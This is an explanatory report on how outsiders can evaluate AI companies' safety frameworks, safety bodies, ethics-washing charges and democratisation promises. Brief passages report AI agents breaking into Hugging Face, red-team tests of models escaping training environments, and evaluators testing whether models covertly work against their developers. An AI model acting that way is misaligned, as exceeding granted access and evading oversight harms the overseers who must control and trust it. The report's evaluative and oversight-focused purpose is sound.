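# Independent evaluation of corporate AI safety commitments and company-funded safety research

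## What do AI companies promise about safety, and what bodies do they set up?

AI companies make public promises about how they will handle the technology's dangers, and they create or fund organisations to study and oversee those dangers. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind all do both. Most of the promises are voluntary, though governments asked for some of them, and since January 2026 California law has required one kind from the largest developers. Independent evaluation means that someone outside the company checks whether it kept its promises and whether keeping them made the technology safer. Evaluators need to check both because a company can fully comply with a weak policy.

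### Principles, frameworks and promises to democratise

Responsible-AI principles state the values a company's AI work should follow, usually without thresholds or procedures. The first of the principles Google published in June 2018 was that its AI applications should be socially beneficial. It is hard to name a product decision that this clearly forbids. Google also listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and those commitments were easier to check. Policies of this kind are now normal well beyond the AI industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 11% of businesses have no responsible-AI policy, down from 24%.

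A safety framework is a company policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies use different names for it, such as "Preparedness Framework" at OpenAI. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. An outsider with enough access could catch a company breaking a promise like that. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone.

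Democratisation commitments are promises to widen access to AI, to its development, to its profits or to decisions about it. OpenAI made a promise about decisions in a blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The post discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and said that whether and how to proceed with a fully autonomous version must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". That sentence leaves open who would make the choices and by what procedure. Such promises also overlap with lobbying. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to establish democratic governance of the most advanced AI, but itself promises only to support calls for action and draft proposals.

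### How a safety framework works

A framework sets out in advance what a company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this using terms from risk management in older industries. One measurable indicator tracks the level of risk, and another tracks how well the controls work. When the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator has to reach a matching one, and if the company cannot achieve that, it should pause.

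The first step is risk identification, where the company decides which dangers its framework covers. Ideally it sorts the known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, treats frameworks as an extra layer on top of ordinary risk management in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It says a risk belongs in that layer when the model adds real danger beyond existing tools, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could be instantaneous or irreversible. This is why most frameworks have little on bias or privacy. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. But each company makes its own choice, and METR lists Cohere's framework as covering malware, child sexual exploitation,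 discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

Next the company sets capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do, or help a person do, that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

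Some thresholds are more quantitative. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. A year at double speed would then bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Applying this second test still requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration, which Anthropic makes itself.

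The company tests a model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, typically before release and often during training. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

Each threshold triggers mitigations. Stelling and colleagues distinguish containment (securing the model against theft) from deployment measures, such as filtering what users can ask and monitoring what they do. When neither suffices, the company needs positive evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards for a High model before the company deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

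Outsiders first saw what the Critical level means in practice on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model, if suitably equipped, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI made it harder for the model to carry out harmful requests, promised to monitor its activity and planned to offer it first to a limited group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. Reaching the highest threshold therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. Halting is the last resort, and not every company promises it. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions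 for halting development.

Last, somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews them and makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Many frameworks leave unclear who has the final say or a veto, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues gave none of the twelve more than 34% of the available marks.

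### The bodies that companies create or fund

"Safety body" is a loose term for any team, board, institute or fund that a company creates or pays for to study or oversee AI safety. For any such body, it is useful to know who employs its staff and who can close it down.

An internal team is made up of employees who can see the models and talk to the engineers who built them, but management can reorganise the team at any time. An advisory board gives advice that the company can ignore. Its members may be outsiders or, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the company's own leaders. A committee of the board of directors differs from both because directors have legal authority over the organisation. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee with that authority in September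 2026.

Other bodies are more separate from the company but still depend on its money. A company can fund a university institute, as Facebook did in 2019 with the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich. The researchers work for the university, but the institute may need more money from the donor when the grant runs out. Several companies can also pool money in an industry fund that makes grants to outside researchers, such as the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum set up with philanthropic donors. Or a company can endow a corporate foundation, a separate legal entity with its own board. The OpenAI Foundation only partly fits that description because its board also oversees safety at the company.

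### Who does the testing

Most evidence about a model's safety comes from the company that built it. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments where it trains new ones. A company can easily repeat such tests and has the best access to the model, but it also chooses the tests and decides which results to publish.

A contractor is an outside firm that does a job the company has specified and reports back to the company. It may bring skills the company lacks. An independent third party chooses its own questions within an agreed scope, reaches its own conclusions, and can publish them even when the company dislikes them.

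Real arrangements fall somewhere between these. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to work as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with access to a company's internal models, records and staff. One, Goodfire, will analyse models during training to help with debugging. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the "primary audience" for that work as OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks much like contracting, even though the findings are also meant for publication. Another, Apollo Research, will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its arrangement is nearer to independence, since the terms reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

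A reviewer's independence depends on financial and personal ties as well as the right to publish. Anthropic rules out organisations with a financial stake in the company, and individuals with close personal ties to its staff, as outside reviewers of its risk reports. It also says it will avoid teams that depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies to survive. The company concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this sort of review.

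Testing a model is also different from a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether the company followed its own framework. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that the company wrote its reports on time and sent them to the right people, but not that its models were safe.

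### From principles to law

Around 2018, AI companies' safety promises were usually lists of principles. In 2023 they shifted to procedures. That July, many leading developers committed to practices such as testing their models for dangerous behaviour, and in September Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That autumn, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific mitigations at each threshold, and be ready to pause if those mitigations were not in place.

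In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to do roughly this. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight paragraphs under three headings.

- Under the first heading, on managing risk, the companies undertake to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. They will set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe the mitigations that will keep risk below them. They will also set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold and keep investing in their ability to do all this. In the extreme case they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
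- Under the second, on accountability, they undertake to keep to those promises and to assign the people and resources this takes.
- Under the third, on transparency, they will report publicly on implementation, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

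Signatories make a strong promise not to build but a weak one to let anyone check, because they could satisfy the last clause by explaining that no outsider takes part.

The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

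Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, comply with it, publish it and review it every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice with similar demands. Anthropic responded by writing a new framework for legal compliance and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one, as it explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Anyone who wants to hold the company to a promise now has to check which document it is in, and which version. The voluntary policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. By August 2026, OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, after its AI agents had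 broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

### Why outsiders find the promises hard to check

AI companies write their own safety commitments, so they also decide how binding those commitments are. Most frameworks qualify serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which makes it difficult to show that a company has broken its commitment.

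The company also holds the evidence that evaluators need. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. Whether a team exists is a simple fact, yet the public had no ready way to tell which account was right. Test results, security arrangements and the reasons for a release are much harder to see from outside.

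A company gains when customers, investors, recruits and governments believe its safety promises. Those promises may be sincere, but a cynical company could publish much the same document. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Much of the relevant behaviour happens inside the company, so outsiders can verify it only if the company lets them in or a law makes it do so.

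## What does a company gain by publishing safety commitments?

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI company has kept its safety promises, yet companies keep making them. One reason is that some of the people who run these companies are worried about the technology. Another is that promises are good for business, even for a company whose leaders aren't worried.

### How promises help a platform business

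Most large AI developers follow a platform strategy, earning money from models, cloud services or tools that others build on. Suppose a bank runs its customer service on another company's model. If the model leaks account details, customers will blame the bank, which can't inspect the model and would find it expensive to switch to another. So the bank wants some assurance before it signs. A published safety framework gives it a document to show its risk managers, and since roughly nine in ten businesses now have some responsible-AI policy, many buyers will want such a document. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, which customers can download and test themselves. This is reasoning from incentives, and sales data would be needed to show how many contracts a framework wins.

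Some companies tell investors that ethics can affect their finances. Green (2021) notes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both warned in filings to the US financial regulator that products people consider unethical could hurt their reputation and financial results. He also quotes a LinkedIn engineer who defended work on algorithmic fairness by saying that a biased product eventually limits the growth of its user base. A company gives up little by making a commitment when, as in these cases, acting ethically also helps its profits.

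AI companies also compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers, many of whom care what their work is for. Losing staff is costly, so a company has reason to reassure them. Many employees left Google after it fired Timnit Gebru, one of its AI ethics researchers, in December 2020. But attempts at reassurance can backfire, as when Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019. Bietti (2021), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, recounts that 2,556 employees signed a petition against one of the council's members, and Google withdrew the council about a week after announcing it.

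A third use of commitments is to hold off government regulation. In an ethnography of Silicon Valley ethics staff cited by Green, researchers routinely heard speakers at industry events present ethics as the self-regulation needed to keep the state out. Something similar happened when the European Commission set up an expert group on AI with 52 members, four of them ethicists. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, and he says industry representatives removed them. In an older precedent, American biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering in the 1970s held a conference at Asilomar in California, left biological warfare off the agenda, and presented what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss.

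California now requires large AI developers to have safety frameworks, which the leading ones had already written. Any company that hoped its framework would prevent legislation did not succeed there, but the law suggests another benefit of moving early. An early company can shape the standard its rivals must later meet, with some influence over which dangers it covers. It also already has the staff and paperwork, while a latecomer has to start from nothing.

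Companies can do the same through joint bodies. Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop good practice. Access Now, a human rights organisation, resigned from it in 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

None of this requires bad faith. A company that cares a great deal about safety also wants customers, good researchers and sensible laws.

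### Legitimacy and decoupling

Sociologists have a word for what companies are seeking here. Legitimacy is a general belief among outsiders that an organisation's conduct is proper and its authority acceptable. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three forms of it:

- Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. The bank grants it when it chooses a supplier whose safeguards protect the bank.
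- Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. A researcher grants it when she joins a company because she thinks it is handling a dangerous technology responsibly.
- Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity. People understand what the organisation is and take its existence for granted.

The cognitive kind is the easiest to overlook because nobody is consciously judging anything. If officials come to assume that a handful of companies will build extremely powerful AI, and that the only sensible question is how those companies should manage it, the companies no longer have to argue for their right to build it. Safety frameworks may encourage this assumption, since they mostly set out the conditions for going ahead.

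Scholars of legitimacy differ on how deliberately organisations seek it. Some study managers who use symbols to win support, while others study industry-wide pressures that lead organisations to copy whatever looks proper. Both accounts seem to fit AI. Anthropic had few examples to copy when it published its policy in September 2023, whereas a company that published a framework after signing the Seoul commitments may just have been doing what similar companies now do.

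The second account goes back to Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They wanted to explain why modern organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures when researchers kept finding that people inside often ignored them. They argued that organisations adopt structures because society sees them as marks of a properly run organisation, and not only to coordinate complicated work, which was the standard explanation. For example, once psychologists had made personnel selection a recognised speciality, all sorts of organisations acquired personnel departments. Adopting the expected structure improves an organisation's chances of survival whether or not it improves the work, and helps fend off accusations of negligence.

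An organisation's formal structure sometimes gets in the way of its work. It would then lose efficiency if it followed its procedures strictly, and support if it openly scrapped them. Meyer and Rowan predict that it will keep the procedures but let its staff's daily work diverge from them, which is known as decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so the organisation inspects itself less and relies on what they call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

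It's easy to imagine this at an AI company whose framework requires certain safeguards before it releases a model above some threshold. If the safeguards were two months late and a competitor was about to launch, the company could delay the release, or it could decide, without anyone lying, that an ambiguous test result falls just below the threshold. Later scholars have also applied the idea to a gap between what an organisation does and the result it claims. A company would have this second problem if it ran every test on schedule but the tests failed to detect the danger, and a compliance review would not reveal the problem.

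Decoupling is likely to be more common over safety than over product quality. Customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, but they have no similar way to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon. The theory gives a reason to look for a gap between a company's commitments and its practice, but it doesn't establish that any particular company has one. A company may also resist inspection for good reasons, such as keeping its security arrangements secret.

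### The charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without accepting real constraints. Green thinks most corporate technology ethics up to 2021 fits this description.

Green first criticises the principles for being abstract. A 2019 review found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which broadly agreed on values such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Green thinks this agreement hides the real disputes, because people who all favour fairness can still disagree completely about what it requires in a given case. Company ethics boards also lacked the power to veto projects, and the principles mostly cover how engineers should design a product, not whether the company should build it or whether its business model causes the harm.

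Companies may not keep ethics commitments that cost them money. A senior researcher quoted in the Silicon Valley ethnography said that if an ethics process looks like a useless roadblock, people won't follow it, "because they do not have to". Green's examples include Microsoft, which published AI principles and promised not to deploy facial recognition where it believed this would endanger democratic freedoms. It then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose facial recognition supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank.

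Most of this evidence consists of individual cases and interviews, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. It also predates safety frameworks, whose thresholds partly address the complaint about abstraction but do much less to address the complaint that the company still judges itself.

Bietti, a legal scholar, reaches a similar verdict through moral philosophy. She argues that in-house ethics work usually does little good for society because the company sets its limits and pays for it. She also thinks such work loses much of its worth as moral inquiry if the people doing it can't follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion. For example, an ethicist might be allowed to recommend fixing a biased facial recognition system but not to ask whether the police should have it.

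Her last objection is that publicising even good work done in good faith can persuade people that a disputed practice has become acceptable, creating what she calls a "legitimacy buffer" around the company. Her main example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on whether particular posts may stay up. She grants that it may bring some transparency, but she thinks it draws attention to individual posts and away from the algorithms that decide what users see, which Facebook can go on developing as it likes.

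Bietti is equally critical of "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Anyone who calls a company's ethics programme a sham is making a moral argument. Bietti also accepts self-regulation in some circumstances, for instance where a public agency would be ineffective and the company's own rules would bring real improvements.

### Something to hold a company to

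The usual reply to the ethics-washing charge is that a published commitment is useful even if the company made it cynically. Employees can quote it in meetings, journalists can compare it with the company's actions, and regulators can ask for proof. Microsoft's investment in AnyVision would have been controversial anyway, but Green himself can call it inconsistent only because Microsoft had written down a promise. Likewise, METR could count how many companies' frameworks contain conditions for halting development only because the companies had published them.

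The interview study *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) gives this reply some support. It found that many people and organisations can press a company, at many points, to take responsible AI more seriously, "with no guaranteed outcomes". Two of its authors disclose that they worked for a company in the responsible-AI business. The study looked for examples of success, so it is evidence that pressure can work but little evidence of how often it does.

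Outside pressure can also change a company's conduct without its ethics programme. In June 2020 IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft followed with similar announcements. Bietti attributes this to political pressure after the death of George Floyd in Minneapolis rather than to decisions made through the companies' ethics processes. This matters for additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. If protesters could have won the same concession anyway, it should not be counted as an effect of the commitment.

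The reply is strongest for commitments that name an action and a condition that someone outside the company could recognise. A promise to be "socially beneficial" may reassure the public, but it gives an employee almost nothing to cite. Microsoft's promise on facial recognition was more specific, but it depended on what Microsoft itself believed.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's AI Principles came out of an employee protest. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was working with the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Green describes the project as part of the department's $7.4 billion investment in AI in 2017, and as a chance for Google to win billions of dollars in later contracts. Employees objected on ethical grounds, and Google withdrew. That June it published the principles, which listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including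 weapons.

The list was more specific than most companies' principles at the time, but it left Google a lot of discretion. Software that analyses drone footage may help someone decide where to aim a weapon, but it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so Google would have to interpret its ban on weapons to decide whether it applied. The ban also didn't cover the many things a defence department buys that are unrelated to weapons, such as email and data storage.

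Green reports that a few years after leaving Project Maven, Google was "aggressively pursuing" new contracts with the Department of Defense, so withdrawing from that one project didn't mean a lasting retreat from military work. He takes this as a sign that Google's ethics had given way to its business. His conclusion is plausible, but seeking contracts doesn't establish it. To show that Google had broken its word, one would need to know what the contracts were for and compare them with the list.

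The order of events is a problem for both sides of the ethics-washing debate. Google gave up Project Maven before the principles existed, so employees won their biggest concession without any written AI principles to cite. That counts against the claim that staff need a published commitment before they can hold a company to account. But the principles were a response to real pressure, and they gave the next group of protesters a clearer standard to appeal to. Their additional effect would show up in contracts that Google later turned down because of them. An obvious weakness was that Google had written the principles alone and could delete them without asking the employees whose protest had led to them.

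### What OpenAI talks about

Another way to study commitments is to look at a company's language over time, as *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) does for OpenAI. The researchers collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, covering December 2015 to July 2025, and reviewed 180 research publications the company wrote or co-wrote. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one, and tracked how often each concept appeared per year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the relevant documents to see how OpenAI used the words.

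The word "ethics" and its variants were rare. They appeared in 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%), and only once in 11 of those. In 2024, the peak year, ethics came up 7 times in the website articles, compared with 386 times for risk and 687 for safety. The word appeared most often in an announcement of a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber had included it. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven contained the word in their text.

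Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 31 of the 180 publications, or about 17%, and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues think the publications differ from the website because academic readers and partners expect some discussion of ethics, while the website addresses a wider public and presents almost everything as safety.

One study concludes that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing, but its word counts don't really support that. Ethics washing requires a company to benefit from using ethical language, and the study's main finding is that OpenAI hardly uses any. A company could also write at length about discrimination or job losses without mentioning "ethics". Word counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. Mentions of "policy" on OpenAI's website jumped to 143 in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement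 learning (training an AI system by trial and error) a "policy" is the rule by which the system chooses its actions.

The study better supports the narrower claim that OpenAI came to discuss its responsibilities mainly in terms of safety and risk. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this framing favours technical staff and compliance specialists over social scientists and affected communities, because it determines whose expertise is considered relevant. That would be an advantage for a company trying to shape standards. But the researchers did not compare OpenAI's language with its conduct, leaving that to future research.

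### When a promise carries information

Safety promises are hard to judge because a careless company can make the same ones as a careful company. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, compares this to greenwashing, where companies exaggerate their environmental record. Both depend on claims that outsiders can't easily verify. One of her examples is a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge but has no policy, board or audits behind it. Her paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how many companies do this.

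A simple signalling model shows when a company gains by making an empty safety promise. Let G be what the company gains if people believe the promise. Let F be the penalty it suffers if people discover that the promise was empty, including fines, lost customers and departing staff. Let p be the probability that they discover it. A careless company expects to gain G and lose pF, so it makes the promise whenever G is greater than pF.

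Suppose a company gains 10 from an empty promise (G) and faces a penalty of 40 if caught (F). If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is 4 and the company gains a net 6. At 50%, the expected penalty is 20 and the company loses a net 10. It breaks even at 25% (10 divided by 40), so the chance of detection must be above 25% to deter the empty promise.

Below 25%, careful and careless companies both make the promise, so outsiders learn nothing from it. If half of all companies were careful, someone who read one company's promise should still put the chance that the company was careful at 50%. Above 25%, careless companies don't make the promise, so it becomes good evidence of care, provided that careful companies don't lose more than they gain by keeping it.

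The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If being believed were worth 50 instead of 10, even certain detection wouldn't deter a careless company, since it would gain 50 and lose only 40. This could matter in an industry where rewards are growing quickly and penalties may not keep pace. Delay also weakens deterrence. If the company's leaders count the penalty as only 20 because it arrives years later, the break-even point rises from 25% to 50%. In the model, a company keeps its whole gain after outsiders expose it. If exposure also wiped out the gain, the break-even point would fall to 20%.

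Vague wording protects a careless company because there may be nothing it could do that would clearly break the promise, so p falls towards zero. A company can also weaken a promise before breaking it, as critics have accused some of doing with their pledges to pause development. Outside evaluators and whistleblowers raise p, while laws and contracts raise F. Nobody knows the real values of p and F for any AI company, but the dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team suggests that p may be low.

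### Do commitments actually raise trust?

The model is based on the assumption that people believe safety promises and reward companies for them. There is little direct evidence for this. Surveys have mostly measured how much people trust AI companies, not whether a commitment changed that trust.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 study by Zhang and Dafoe in which Americans rated every AI governance problem they were asked about as important. The respondents had only low to moderate trust in companies, governments or joint bodies to manage AI. But Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey in June 2018, the same month Google published its AI Principles, so the answers can't show whether publishing principles raises trust.

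*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared how much the American public and machine-learning researchers trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, with higher scores meaning more trust. Among researchers, OpenAI averaged 1.50, Microsoft 1.43, Google 1.35 and Facebook 0.58. The public gave Microsoft 1.26, Google 1.20 and Facebook 0.78. Microsoft, Google and Facebook all had ethics teams or advisory bodies around this time, but both groups trusted Facebook far less than the other two. Scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, probably explain more of the difference than any published principles.

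Commitments may also backfire. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of the research, warns that users may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. It also describes the view that public trust depends on an authority that makes organisations take their responsibilities seriously and checks how they interpret the rules.

An experiment could help answer this question by showing a company's safety framework to a random half of a group of corporate buyers, then asking the whole group whether they would sign a contract with the company. Few members of the public will ever read a safety framework, so buyers, job applicants and officials are better subjects. Convincing a few hundred of them could benefit a company greatly but would barely change the results of a national opinion poll.

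## What does a promise to democratise AI commit a company to?

AI companies often promise to "democratise" the technology, which could mean anything from selling a cheap chatbot to letting the public decide whether to build a dangerous model. An outsider therefore has to work out what a company promised before checking whether it kept the promise. Researchers are vague about the word too. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examines how papers on language processing and machine learning use it, and reports that 59% of them didn't state how the democratising would happen and 75% didn't state what it was for.

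### Four different promises

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that AI companies mean by "democratising AI": giving more people a share in its use, its development, its profits or its governance. One of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind.

Democratising use means making AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft, for example, said it would take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all", partly by building it into every application. A company keeps this promise if people who couldn't use the technology before now can. Prices, supported languages and user numbers in poorer countries would be evidence. So would a comparison of the free version with the paid one, since companies generally charge for their more powerful tools. But companies want more customers anyway, so a growing number of users doesn't show that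 the promise changed anything.

Wider use isn't always desirable either. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would mainly help pharmaceutical researchers but which others could repurpose to find new toxins. To share the benefits without widening access to the tool, a small group could use it under supervision and make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

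Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI. Companies can publish their models, lend computing power, teach people to program or make tools that need no programming. In one of the more ambitious attempts, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face coordinated over 1,000 volunteers to build BLOOM, a language model that worked in 46 languages. The French government helped pay for it. A company keeps this kind of promise if outsiders can study, change and build on its models, and have the computing power to do so.

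Democratising profits means sharing the money that AI earns. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, has said it would be a failure if most of the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". A commitment to prevent that would have to name a sum or formula, a recipient and a date. The Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal, comes closer. A company that adopted it would have to donate a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set fraction of the world's economic output, such as 1%. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so at 1% a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $1 trillion. Signing today would have no immediate cost, but the promise would still be valuable because it would bind the company before it earned the money.

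Democratising governance means sharing influence over decisions about AI, including who may use it and whether to release it. A company keeps this promise when it lets other people make a decision it would otherwise make itself, and accepts the result even if it dislikes it.

The four promises can conflict. If the public wanted to restrict access to a model and the company published it anyway, the company would let more people take part in AI development by overriding the public. Seger and colleagues think governance should take precedence in such cases, because wider access is only good if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. They suggest that companies say "broad accessibility" if they only mean "available to everyone".

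Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it alone made the irreversible decision to publish a model.

### Why a company would give a model away

A company that gives away a model loses whatever it could have charged for it. It can still gain overall if it sells something that people need in order to use the model, which economists call a complement.

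Suppose a hospital will pay up to $100,000 a year for an AI system. If the model costs $60,000, the hospital has at most $40,000 left for the chips or cloud service that run it. If the model is free, it can spend the whole $100,000 on computing. A small clinic with a budget of $50,000, which couldn't afford the model before, can now buy computing too. Together, the two could spend up to $150,000 on computing, up from $40,000. Competition between chip makers would keep any one of them from collecting all of that, but a dominant chip maker could expect a large share.

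This helps explain why Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, supports open-weight models. Some of its biggest customers, including Google and OpenAI, are developing their own chips. Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, explains that Nvidia therefore gains if more companies and governments buy its processors to train their own models. It also cites an analyst firm's figure of $26 billion for Nvidia's five-year commitment to open models. Calcalist's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* describes the purchase as a bet that open models will drive future demand.

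Free software libraries can tie developers to a company more gradually. Developers who use a library build up skills and code that would be hard to replace. If the library works best with one company's chips or cloud service, those developers will tend to buy them too. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that France's competition authority was concerned about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA, the software used to program Nvidia's chips.

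A free model can also weaken rivals. If it is nearly as good as a competitor's paid model, the competitor has to cut its price or lose customers. This suits a company like Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and has less to lose when the price of models falls.

A profit motive makes a company more likely to keep a promise of openness while openness is profitable. If the company's business changes so that openness is no longer profitable, it may break the promise.

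### What open weights leave out

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) argue in *Open (For Business)* that companies use the word "open" inconsistently, and often more as aspiration or marketing than as a technical description. A later paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that claims about openness often divert scrutiny from how concentrated the industry is.

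Openness might leave that concentration in place, because someone who downloads a model gets its finished parameters, also called weights, but not the data or the thousands of chips used to train it. She therefore can't build its successor. To offer the model to millions of people, she will probably have to rent computing from one of a few large companies, possibly the one that published the model. Those companies are also tied to each other. Kirkwood reports that the UK's competition regulator found over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

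Open weights also fall short of full open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published one for AI in October 2024. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) describe it as requiring developers to provide the code, the parameters and information about the data, and to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

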